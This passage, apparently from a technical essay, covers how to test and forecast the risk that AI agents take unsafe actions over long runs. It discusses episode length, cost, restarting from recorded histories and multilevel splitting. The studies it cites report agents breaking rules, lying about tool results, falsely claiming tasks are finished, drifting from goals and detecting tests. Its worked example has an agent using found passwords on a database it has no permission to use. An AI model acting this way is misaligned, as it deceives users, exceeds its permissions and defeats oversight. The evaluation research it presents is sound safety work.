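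These curves can't be used to estimate the hazard of unsafe actions, for the same reasons that the shapes Hamilton and Ord drew from METR's data can't. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 finished 89.7% of tasks after a long history when the request repeated the rule, and 88.7% when it did not. Measuring only task success would have shown almost no difference, but the share of runs that broke the rule rose from 1.0% to 12.4% when the request did not repeat it.

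Many of the failures involved no unsafe action. In 10.9% of the long-history runs without a reminder, GPT-5.5 left the task unfinished without crossing a safety boundary. Jia and colleagues judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no real progress on 46% of tasks, though fewer than 1% of its episodes were unsafe.

Across the 12 models in their study, however, those with higher unsafe rates generally completed fewer tasks. Success rates may therefore help rank models on some tests, but they don't measure when in a run unsafe actions are likely. Greater persistence, like that of the OpenAI model, could even move the two hazards in opposite directions.

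## Few long episodes or many short ones

A developer has to choose the length of the test episodes before knowing whether the agent's hazard rises or falls. The test in the running example used 1,000 episodes of 50 steps, about 50,000 steps in total. The same number of steps would cover 100 episodes of 500 steps, or 10 episodes of 5,000 steps, the full length of the deployment run.

### When every episode is safe

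If no unsafe action occurs in n episodes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n on the cumulative hazard of an episode. The limit is 0.003 for the 50-step episodes, 0.03 for the 500-step episodes and 0.3 for the 5,000-step episodes. The developer has to multiply the first two limits by 100ᵏ and 10ᵏ to get limits on H(5,000), and so needs a value for the shape parameter k.

| Test | Limit on H(5,000) if k = 0.5 | If k = 1 | If k = 2 |
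| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 × 50 steps | 0.03 (3% risk) | 0.3 (26%) | 30 (nearly 100%) |
| 100 × 500 steps | 0.09 (9%) | 0.3 (26%) | 3 (95%) |
| 10 × 5,000 steps | 0.3 (26%) | 0.3 (26%) | 0.3 (26%) |

With a constant hazard, all three tests give the same limit, because the limit depends only on total exposure. If the hazard rises, longer episodes give a lower limit. If it falls, the 50-step episodes give the lowest limit, but evidence that the hazard falls would have to come from outside the clean test.

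Only the full-length runs can bound the risk without an assumption about how the hazard changes during a run. If a 5,000-step run had more than a 26% chance of an unsafe action, ten runs in a row would all be safe less than 5% of the time. The runs still have to be independent and resemble the deployment run.

A limit of 26% is weak, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300 clean full-length runs, or 1.5 million steps. Reaching 1% with 50-step episodes takes the same number of steps but requires the developer to assume a constant hazard, so full-length runs remove the need for that assumption without adding steps.

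### When some episodes are unsafe

If the tests produce some unsafe actions, the developer can estimate k. The variance of the projected ln H(5,000) is then roughly (1 + (k ln r)²)/d, where d is the number of events, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. The next table applies this formula to the two shorter lengths, with H(50) = 0.005 throughout.

| Shape k | Events expected, 1,000 × 50 | Standard error | Events expected, 100 × 500 | Standard error |
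| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1.31 | 2.0 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.11 | 5 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 3.12 | 15.8 | 0.90 |

These standard errors are on a log scale, so small differences matter. The 95% range extends a factor of 6 above and below the estimate when the standard error is 0.90, and a factor of about 450 when it is 3.12.

Longer episodes reduce the distance to step 5,000, which always helps, but they also change the number of unsafe actions observed. When k is 1.5, later steps are more dangerous, so 500-step episodes produce three times as many unsafe actions from the same budget, and both effects improve the forecast. When k is 0.6, most of the danger comes early, so 500-step episodes spend most of their steps where little happens. The loss of unsafe actions then nearly cancels the gain from the shorter distance. According to the formula, longer episodes always give a smaller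 error if k is 1 or more, and shorter episodes always give a smaller error if k is 0.5 or less.

The formula is a poor guide when events are few. When two events are expected, there is a 41% chance of getting none or only one, which is too few for a usable estimate of k, compared with a 4% chance when five are expected. The small advantage of the 500-step episodes at k = 0.6 therefore does not hold in practice.

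Ten full-length runs require no extrapolation, but they can leave the risk uncertain when the hazard falls over time. If k is 0.6, the true risk is 7.6%, and there is a 45% chance that all ten runs are safe. The developer could then conclude only that the risk is below 26%. If k is 1.5, nearly all of the ten runs will contain an unsafe action. Ten runs are too few to distinguish a risk of 99% from one of 90%, but few developers would need to know the difference.

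### What went wrong in product testing

Manufacturers have long faced the same choice between running a few units to failure and stopping a larger test early. The 28-unit test that Zelen and Dannemiller studied stopped early, and it nearly always passed bad units when the hazard rose steeply.

The error comes from stopping the test early, at the 14th failure. With k = 3 and a true average life of 500 hours, that failure comes at about hour 495, when half the units are still running. The constant-hazard estimate divides the total running time by the number of failures, which gives an average life of about 850 hours. This is too high because the surviving units add hours to the total but no failures, although most of them are about to fail.

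The same test works much better when every unit runs until it fails. Samaniego and Chong note that a rising hazard then makes errors rarer than planned for the 500-hour and 1,000-hour units the test was designed to tell apart. The test is still unreliable for units in between. With k = 3, units with an average life of 750 hours pass as 1,000-hour units 84% of the time, compared with 62% under a constant hazard.

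Using many short agent episodes is like using the test that stops early, but more extreme, because nearly all the episodes are still safe when they end. Suppose k is 1.5, so the true risk over 5,000 steps is 99%. A developer who assumed a constant hazard would project a risk of 39% from the 50-step episodes and 79% from the 500-step episodes, regardless of how many of each they ran.

Samaniego and Chong warn against adding units to get the required failures sooner when the hazard rises, because the total running time the test might need then grows without limit with the number of units. In one of their examples, a tester who knows that k is 2 needs only 4 failures instead of 15. But if the tester uses more than 48 units to get those 4 failures quickly, the total running time could exceed that of the 15-failure plan. That threshold is 12 units per failure, and the agent test is far above it,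 with 200 episodes per unsafe action.

### Why developers use short episodes

Short tests finish sooner. If each step takes 20 seconds and all the episodes run at the same time, a 50-step test takes 17 minutes and a 5,000-step test takes 28 hours. More computers would not shorten the long test, since each step has to wait for the one before it. When the hazard is high early on, short episodes also produce more unsafe actions from the same budget, which gives the developer more cases to study and fix.

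Early steps are also cheaper. Before each step, the agent's software normally sends the model the whole history of the run, so later steps involve far more text. Providers charge much less for text the model has recently processed, because they can reuse stored, or *cached*, results. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) analysed 600 runs of coding agents and calculated that 98.6% of the text sent to the models could come from such a cache. Even so, the cost of a run grows faster than its number of steps, because the user pays a little for each piece of text again at every later step. The number of steps explained 84% of the variation between runs in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of the tool results explained only 4%.

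Suppose each step adds 300 tokens of tool results and 200 tokens written by the model. Suppose also that, as is typical, written tokens cost five times as much as new input and cached tokens cost a tenth as much. The new text at each step then costs as much as 1,300 tokens of new input. Rereading the history adds the equivalent of about 1,200 tokens per step in a 50-step episode and about 12,500 in a 500-step episode, so the average step costs about 5.5 times as much in the longer episode. A 5,000-step run would cost about the same per step as a 500-step episode if the software condensed the history every 500 steps, and far more if it never did.

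For the price of the 1,000 short episodes, the developer could therefore afford only about 18 episodes of 500 steps, or fewer than two full-length runs. This changes the comparison:

| Shape k | Standard error, 1,000 × 50 | Standard error, 18 × 500 (same price) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

For the same money, the longer episodes are better only if the hazard rises. The right-hand column is only a rough guide because 18 episodes produce so few events. Long fixed instructions at the start of every episode would narrow the price difference.

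Real costs are less regular than this, so a developer can't convert a sum of money into an exact number of steps. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined runs by eight models on 500 software problems. In a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached text was the largest expense in every phase of the work, but in the run traced step by step, the cost jumped whenever the agent opened new files or ran tests. When a model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest.

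Bai and colleagues also found that agents went back to view and edit the same files more often in the more expensive attempts at a problem. If the same happens in long safety tests, many of the later steps will give the agent no new opportunity to break a rule.

### One long task or many short ones

Short episodes can also cover more tasks, which can outweigh every advantage of the long runs. Suppose 10% of tasks have a hazard of 0.001 per step and the rest have none. If the deployment run consists of 100 different tasks of 50 steps each, with nothing carried over between them, its risk is 39%.

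A test of 1,000 short episodes, each on a different task, would include about 100 risky tasks and produce about five unsafe actions. The chance of observing no unsafe actions is below 1%, and the constant-hazard projection from five events would be about right.

Suppose the developer instead runs ten 5,000-step episodes, each on a single task. There is a 35% chance that all ten are safe, nearly always because none of the tasks is risky. In that case, the developer would conclude that the risk is at most 26%, when it is really 39%. More runs of this kind wouldn't correct the error, because the share with an unsafe action would settle at about 10%, the risk of a run that stays on one task.

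The long episodes fail here because they cover too few tasks. If each run covered 100 different tasks, as the deployment run does, about four of the ten runs would contain an unsafe action.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the information lost by staying on the same tasks. With R observations per task, the variance of the average is

1 + (R − 1)ρ

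times what it would be if every observation came from a separate task. Here ρ is the correlation between observations on the same task. In the example, each long run amounts to 100 stretches of 50 steps, and ρ is about 0.044. The variance is then 5.4 times as large, so the 1,000 stretches contain about as much information as 186 episodes on separate tasks. (This ignores the fact that a run stops at its first unsafe action.)

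New tasks also cost money, since someone has to write each one and check that it works. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the choice from the other side: with a fixed budget, every extra run on one task uses resources that could have covered another. Zhou and colleagues calculate the number of runs per task that gives the most precise result:

best number of runs per task = √(w/b × cost of a new task / cost of a run)

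where w is the variance between runs of the same task and b is the variance between tasks. They measured both by giving 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed every time or failed every time, so repeating runs added little. If a new problem cost as much as ten runs, the best number would be about two.

A developer measuring rare unsafe actions has more reason to repeat expensive test tasks than someone measuring coding ability. In the example above, even a risky task produces an unsafe action in only 5% of 50-step episodes, so a single episode provides little information about its task. With the same costs, the best number would be about 15 episodes per task.

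### Mixing lengths

A test can include episodes of several lengths. Statisticians have studied where to take measurements to best predict a curve beyond the measured range. Hoel and Levine solved this problem for polynomials in 1964, and *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth* (Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà, 2019) restates their result. For a straight line, all the measurements should be at the two ends of the range. *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1965) extends the result to some curves that are not polynomials.

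With a Weibull hazard, a plot of ln H against ln t is a straight line. Suppose the developer can measure ln H at any length from 50 to 500 steps and wants to predict it at 5,000. The best plan is to take a third of the measurements at 50 steps and two thirds at 500.

If the line might bend, the developer also needs measurements in the middle, at about 158 steps. Allowing for a simple bend (a quadratic curve) makes the variance of the prediction 32 times as large, even with the best choice of lengths. This helps explain why forecasts with flexible curves become so uncertain beyond the data.

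The theorem doesn't fit agent tests exactly. It assumes that all measurements are independent and equally precise, but measurements of rare events are less precise at some lengths than at others. A 500-step episode also includes a 50-step episode, so it provides information about both ends of the range.

A mixed test with the same 50,000 steps could have 400 episodes of 50 steps, 30 of 500 and 3 of 5,000. The next table compares it with the single-length tests. The standard errors in the table come from the same kind of calculation, adjusted because long runs often stop early at an unsafe action.

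| Test | Episodes | Standard error if k = 0.6 | If k = 1 | If k = 1.5 | Limit on risk if all are safe, with no assumed shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 × 50 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | none |
| 100 × 500 | 100 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | none |
| Mixed | 433 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 63% |

The mixed test does at least as well as either of the others for all three shapes, and it can cover four times as many tasks as the 500-step test. The short episodes constrain the start of the curve, and the three long runs constrain the end. The long runs could also reveal a jump in the hazard at step 1,000, which no number of 500-step episodes would show. But with only three long runs, even if the risk of a full-length run were 50%, all three would be safe one time in eight.

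The three lengths are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. *Planning Life Tests in which Units are Inspected for Failure* (1986) similarly recommends equal spacing in log time as an alternative to equal intervals, especially when the failure rate falls over time. The paper covers products that testers can inspect only from time to time. It addresses when to inspect, not when to stop, but a developer who pays people to review long logs at intervals must also decide when to inspect.

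Other planning methods for Weibull tests cover narrower cases. *Sample Sizes for Estimating the Weibull Hazard Function from Censored Samples* (Meeker, Escobar and Hill, 1992) shows how many units a tester needs to estimate the hazard at one chosen time when the test stops at a fixed time. *Bayesian Life Test Planning for the Weibull Distribution with Given Shape Parameter* (Meeker) assumes that the tester already knows the shape. For an agent, the tester would have to take the shape from an earlier model, which is risky.

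Giving agents longer tasks does not by itself produce longer episodes. The study by Khanal and colleagues included tasks that take people more than two hours, but it stopped every episode at 50 steps. Raising the step limit may not be enough either, because many agents finish or give up first. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), which studies how agents handle long histories, notes that most full episodes spend little time near the context limit, so it also starts tests from recorded long histories.

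### How many episodes should reach each step

The mixed test above assumed a Weibull curve when it combined the three lengths. A developer who wants no such assumption can use a result from reinforcement learning, the field in which programs learn by trial and error. Poiani, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation*, ask how to divide a fixed number of simulated steps between episodes of different lengths when estimating the total reward that a program collects. If the episode lengths are fixed in advance, the variance of the estimate is

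f₁/n₁ + f₂/n₂ + … + f_T/n_T

where nₜ is the number of episodes that reach step t. The number fₜ measures how much the reward at step t varies between episodes, including how it varies together with later rewards. If the program can earn a reward only at the last step, every episode should run to the end. If it can earn one only at the first step, every episode should stop there.

For rare unsafe actions, fₜ nearly equals the hazard at step t. The variance is then smallest when nₜ is proportional to the square root of the hazard, provided the hazard never rises. If the hazard rises throughout, the formula would require more episodes at late steps than at early ones. This is impossible because every episode that reaches step 4,000 has also passed through step 40. The best plan is then to run all the episodes to full length.

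The result for a falling hazard is more surprising. With k = 0.6 and 50,000 steps, the best plan starts 44 episodes, of which 20 reach step 50 and 8 reach step 5,000. Its variance is only 6% lower than that of ten full-length runs. Even when the early steps are the most dangerous, a developer who assumes nothing about the hazard's shape should use most of the steps on very long runs, because H(5,000) includes the hazard of every late step and only runs that reach those steps can measure it. Short episodes produce large savings only when the developer assumes a curve for the hazard.

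### Extending a test in stages

Before testing, the developer doesn't know which of these plans is best, so Poiani and colleagues split the budget into batches. The first batch consists of full-length episodes and shows roughly where the rewards vary most. Each later batch puts more steps there but still includes at least one full-length episode, in case the first estimate was wrong.

They tested the staged method against two fixed plans on four simulated control problems. One plan ran every episode to full length. The other, from *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (2023), cut many episodes short because later rewards counted for less. When a robot had to cross a room and was rewarded only on arrival, the plan with many short episodes did badly. In another problem, where nearly all the variation came early, full-length episodes wasted most of their steps. The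 staged method matched the full-length plan on the robot problem and beat both plans on the other.

A developer testing for unsafe actions has no reason to give later steps less weight, since deleting a database does as much harm at step 4,000 as at step 4. Unsafe actions are also much rarer than the rewards in these simulations. If a first batch of full-length runs contains at most one unsafe action, the developer can't tell from it at which steps the hazard is high.

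Starting with short episodes may therefore be more practical. The developer could run 433 episodes to step 50 and save the state of each. If many contain an unsafe action, the agent needs fixing before any long runs. Otherwise, the developer could continue 33 of them to step 500 and 3 of those to step 5,000. This produces the mixed test from the table above with the same number of steps.

Before seeing any results, the developer should randomly choose which episodes to extend. Extending suspicious-looking episodes would help find failures, but it would make the later steps seem more dangerous than they are in a typical run.

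Using early results to allocate the rest of the budget can also bias the final estimate, as Poiani and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) shows one way to avoid this when choosing how often to repeat each task. Its method makes a few pilot runs on every task, then gives more of the remaining runs to tasks whose results seem to vary more. Before the test begins, the evaluator fixes how much the pilot and later runs will each count towards the final score. For a safety test, the developer could similarly write down the r
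ule for extending episodes and the method for combining the stages before running anything.

### Checking a forecast on longer episodes

Longer episodes can also test a forecast, if the developer keeps them out of the calculation that produced it. Suppose the developer expects a constant hazard based on the 1,000 short episodes, and so forecasts about five unsafe actions in 100 episodes of 500 steps. If the forecast is correct, the chance of ten or more is only 3%. If k is really 1.5, the chance is 93%, so the test would probably reveal the problem.

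It is worse at detecting a falling hazard. The chance of seeing at most one unsafe action is 4% under the constant-hazard forecast and still only 41% if k is really 0.6, so the developer would usually fail to notice that the forecast was too pessimistic.

These figures are based on an H(50) of exactly 0.005. The short test produced only five events, so the true value could be more than twice as high. In that case, ten unsafe actions in the longer episodes might reflect a higher risk at every step rather than a rising hazard. Knowing the steps at which those actions occurred would help distinguish the two explanations. A forecast that passes the check at 500 steps may still fail at 5,000, because the hazard could change anywhere in between.

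The developer needs to record the forecast before looking at the longer episodes. The developer can then use those episodes to make a better estimate, but can't also use them to check it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this kind of check on a different extrapolation. They predicted what would happen when a model received many more queries than its developer had tested. Most of their experiments used queries designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful answer. This probability can be well above zero even if the model refuses in every test, so it provides information that a count of harmful answers would miss.

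Their method uses only the ten riskiest queries in the test. For each one, they plot −ln(−ln p), where p is the chance of a harmful answer, against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that are at least that risky. The points should fall close to a straight line, according to extreme value theory. Extending the line predicts how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set.

They then compared the predictions with the real results for larger sets of queries they had set aside. When they used 900 queries to predict the results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their tests of the worst query for misuse, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all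 the queries.

The extrapolation ratio of 100 is the same as in the running example, but the problem is easier because Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. The 90,000th query was therefore no more dangerous on average than the first. They did not test what happens when the kind of query changes. In an agent's run, later steps may be more dangerous than earlier ones, since step 4,000 may come after a dozen summaries, a stolen password or a change of task. Their results apply more directly to forecasting the risk of a hundred separate short runs than the risk of one long run.

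Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to decide how to spend a test budget. A tester could generate many attack queries with a cheap model, or a tenth to a hundredth as many with a more expensive one. The forecasts picked the option that found the more dangerous query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, includes only the 79% figure. A developer could compare short and long agent episodes in the same way, by running a small test of each and forecasting which would produce more information for the money. To check such forecasts for 5,000-step runs, the developer would have to hold back some runs of that length.

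## Starting tests partway through long runs

A developer can test how an agent behaves at step 4,000 without running the earlier steps live. The developer loads the first 3,999 steps of a recorded run, as if the agent had just taken them, and watches what it does next. The recorded history up to a chosen step is called a *prefix*.

The developer picks a recorded run that reached the chosen step without an unsafe action, then restores the agent's history and environment, including files, permissions and running programs, as they were at that step. The agent continues for a short stretch, and the developer records the first unsafe action, if any. By repeating this from many starting points, the developer can measure the hazard in every part of the run, including late steps that short episodes starting at step 1 would not reach.

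Suppose the developer divides the 5,000 steps into 100 stretches of 50 and tests each stretch ten times. That makes 1,000 tests and about 50,000 steps, as in the original test. Ten tests of a stretch should produce about ten times its cumulative hazard in unsafe actions. Adding up all the stretches gives

estimated H(5,000) = total number of unsafe actions / 10

Five unsafe actions would give an H(5,000) of 0.5 and a risk of 39%. Because the tests cover every step equally, this calculation needs no shape parameter, whether the hazard rises, falls or jumps. The only statistical error comes from the count of five, so the standard error of ln H(5,000) is 1/√5, or about 0.45, compared with 2.11 when every episode started at step 1. The 95% range now extends a factor of 2.4 either way instead of 62.

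| Shape k | Unsafe actions expected, all starting at step 1 | Standard error | Unsafe actions expected, spread over the run | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | too few events |
| 1 | 5 | 2.1 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 3.1 | 49 | 0.14 |

The spread-out test covers each step ten times, so it is about as precise as ten full-length runs. If no unsafe action occurs, it gives the same 26% limit on the risk. But the stretches can all run at once, so the test takes minutes instead of a day, and they can come from 1,000 different tasks instead of ten. The developer can also test late steps more often than early ones, for example around the point where the software condenses the agent's history.

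### What the comparison leaves out

The calculation behind the standard error of 0.45 doesn't count the steps needed to record the prefixes. Recording a separate run for each of the 1,000 prefixes would take about 2.5 million steps, fifty times as many as the test itself. Ten full-length runs, totaling 50,000 steps, could supply all the prefixes, but if the agent under test produced those runs, they would already provide about as much information as the stretches. The design therefore saves the most steps when the developer already has logs of long runs, which usually come from an older model.

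Long histories are also expensive to load. With the prices assumed earlier, and software that condenses the history every 500 steps, a typical 50-step stretch costs roughly six times as much as a 50-step episode from step 1. The original test's budget would therefore cover only about 160 stretches. If the hazard is constant, the developer would expect to see 0.8 unsafe actions on average, with a 45% chance of seeing none.

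Restoring the environment can be harder still. A log of the agent's messages doesn't contain every file on its computer, so the developer needs snapshots from the original run. The developer also can't return a live website or a colleague's inbox to its earlier state. Small inconsistencies can make a model suspect that it is being tested. A reply under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives two examples of possible triggers, a tool returning an error and a file that has changed since the model last looked at it, both of which also happen in real use.

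### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has tested new models on recorded histories at a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They pick user messages at random and delete everything after them. The new model writes the next response, and an automated grader checks it for bad behaviour. The share of responses with a given behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

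The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involve harmful content or harm to the user, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include lying about tool results, claiming to have finished an unfinished task, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecasts for three releases with the rates in real use. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a forecast of 0.5 for H(5,000) were wrong by that factor, the true risk would be 28% or 53% instead of 39%.

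Some errors were much larger. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. If H(5,000) were underestimated by the same factor, an event with a projected risk of 39% would be nearly certain. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they came closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

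According to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If each message counts as one step and the risk is the same at every step, a behaviour at that threshold would still have about a 2.5% chance of occurring in a 5,000-step run.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their next action depends on files and network services. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the tools. They gave this second model the original run, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded runs by OpenAI employees' coding agents.

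To test realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same history, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this extra help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 49.5% result shows only that the judge could not tell the two apart. A simulated tool response can look plausible and still lead the agent to act differently than it would have after the real one. As a further check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own recorded runs, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the originals.

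Deployment Simulation tests only part of the design described above. In the ChatGPT studies, it regenerates a single response. The coding version regenerates the agent's final turn, which can include many tool calls, but it doesn't estimate a separate hazard for each part of a long run. The forecasts are average rates per response over the mix of short and long conversations people had. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve those forecasts in preliminary experiments, but a rate per response can be accurate without showing how risk builds up over 5,000 steps.

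### Histories the new model would not have written

The main flaw of the design is that an older model's prefixes may differ from the histories the new model would create. The new model's hazard at step 4,000 is an average over the situations its own runs would have reached by then, whereas stretches started from old prefixes average over the situations the older model reached.

Suppose the new model has a hazard of 0.001 per step if it has found a file of passwords and 0.00005 if it hasn't. If 5% of the older model's prefixes include the file, the test's estimate of the risk over 5,000 steps is 39%. But if the new model explores more, and half of its still-safe runs would include the file at any given step, the true risk is 93%. Testing more stretches would reduce the random error in the estimate but leave it near 39%. A developer who recorded which prefixes included the file could give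 those prefixes more weight, but would need to know how often the new model finds it.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make a similar assumption in their work on dangerous tasks, where testers start an agent from prepared states. They assume that the agent succeeds at least as often from those states as from states it reaches by itself, and they point out that the test does not check this.

Old prefixes can also make a new model look worse than it is. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a stock-trading simulation to maximise profit, while other messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the newer models followed their instructions almost perfectly. The researchers then had them take over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although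 neither had drifted in its own runs. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

A new model may also detect that it did not write the history. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters. When asked whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly reported the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the kind of insertion, and never reported one when the text was its own.

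Models rarely remarked on inserted turns when only asked to continue, but their behaviour could still change. When the inserted text was a complete earlier answer, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the text as foreign. If the same happened with a prefix heading towards an unsafe action, the test would underestimate the hazard.

Some of the clues are accidental. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software had added hidden tags to recorded messages, and that removing the tags changed how often models disowned the messages. OpenAI's simulated conversations seemed natural by comparison. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, so the result doesn't show how a new model reacts to an older model's history.

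Once the new model has some long runs of its own, the developer can test the same steps from prefixes of those runs and from prefixes of an older model's runs. Williams and colleagues made this comparison after GPT-5.4's release. They calculated that, with a perfect simulation of the environment, using GPT-5.2's conversations would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The mismatch could be larger for agents, because a long agent run consists mostly of the agent's own actions and their results, while in a chat the user writes much of the history.

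Another partial remedy is to let the new model work for, say, 100 steps before measurement begins. Its recent history is then its own, although the files and decisions it inherited remain. If the model takes an unsafe action during those 100 steps, the developer has to discard the run, because any unsafe action measured later would not be the first.

### Why prefixes must be safe so far

The hazard applies only to runs that are still safe, so a prefix that already contains an unsafe action can't be used to measure it. Checking a prefix means applying the same definition of an unsafe action that is used to measure the hazard to the whole prefix, including blocked attempts if the definition counts them.

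Dropping this condition can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose an agent has a 0.0001 chance of taking an unsafe action at each step until the first one, and ten times that chance at each step afterwards, perhaps because it now has a password. The true risk of at least one unsafe action over 5,000 steps is 39%. If the developer includes prefixes with earlier unsafe actions, taken from runs that followed the same pattern, the test gives about 77%. Dropping the condition can also understate the risk. An agent that has already leaked a customer list may have nothing left to leak, so prefixes that include the leak would make late steps look safer.

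Differences between tasks distort the projected risk even if an unsafe action has no effect on later behaviour. In the earlier example, 1% of tasks had a hazard of 0.0139 per step and the rest had none, so a 5,000-step run on a randomly chosen task had a risk of 1%. Without the survivor condition, 1% of the prefixes at every step come from risky tasks. The 1,000 stretches then produce about five unsafe actions, and the projected risk is 39%. With the condition, nearly all the late prefixes come from harmless tasks, and the test gives the correct risk of 1%.

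That works only if the old and new models are equally dangerous on the risky tasks. Suppose the new model's hazard on them is ten times lower. Over 5,000 steps, it would still almost certainly take an unsafe action on a risky task, so its overall risk remains about 1%. But most of the old model's runs on those tasks had an unsafe action within the first few hundred steps, so the survivor condition removes them from the later prefixes. The test then gives an estimated risk of only 0.1%. To avoid this, the developer would have to group the prefixes by task and calculate the risk for each group separately.

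Deployment Simulation forecasts how often a behaviour occurs across all responses, including repeats, so it doesn't need a survivor condition. A developer would have to remove conversations that had already gone wrong before adding up its rates to get the chance of a first unsafe action.

### Multilevel splitting

Spreading tests evenly over a run is inefficient if nearly all the danger comes from a few unusual situations. *Multilevel splitting*, a rare-event simulation method from the 1950s, concentrates the tests on those situations. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes the idea, which is to write a small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities.

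Suppose the unsafe action is running a script against a customer database that the agent has no permission to use. The agent must first open a file of passwords, then write a script that contains one of them. The developer saves the state of every run that opens the file, starts new runs from those states, and does the same for every run that writes the script.

| Starting point | Runs | Next level | Runs that reach it | Conditional probability |
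| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 1,000 | Opens the password file | 50 | 5% |
| File opened | 1,000 | Writes a script with a password | 40 | 4% |
| Script written | 1,000 | Runs it on the database | 50 | 5% |

The estimated risk is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If all the saved states at a level are equally dangerous, the standard error is about 25% of the estimate. Running the agent from step 1 each time would take about 160,000 runs to reach the same precision. With 3,000 such runs, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no unsafe action.

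Each new run has to keep the original deadline. If the agent opens the file at step 3,000 of a 5,000-step run, new runs started from that point have only 2,000 steps left. The saved states come from the new model's own runs, which avoids the mismatch with an older model. However, the first stage still has to include runs long enough for the agent to reach the first level.

### When the levels are badly chosen

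Multiplying the success rates leaves out any route that skips a level. If the agent could also reach the database without a password, the estimate of 1 in 10,000 would be too low. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found this problem when estimating how often agents complete difficult tasks in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They divided ten tasks into milestones, started new runs from runs that had passed the previous milestone, and multiplied the success rates.

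When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates agreed with direct testing on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the estimates were consistently too low, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks. The tasks were highly sequential, which should have favoured the method.

Levels also fail if they group states with very different chances of leading to the unsafe action. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the runs that open the password file do so after a summary has dropped the rule against using it, and that nearly all the danger comes from those runs. A first stage that saves 50 states would include none from those runs 36% of the time, and the estimate would then be close to zero. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) recommends levels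 at which every state has the same chance of reaching the target. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) warns that levels that ignore a system's timers are ineffective when the rare event depends on timing. For an agent, the number of steps since it last saw a rule could matter in the same way.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proved that a version of the method gives the right answer on average, no matter how the tester measures progress towards the event. But with a poor measure, most estimates can be far too low and a few far too high. Confidence intervals from different measures may then fail to overlap, which the researchers call "apparent bias". They suggest comparing results from several measures, because if the results disagree, at least one measure needs more runs.

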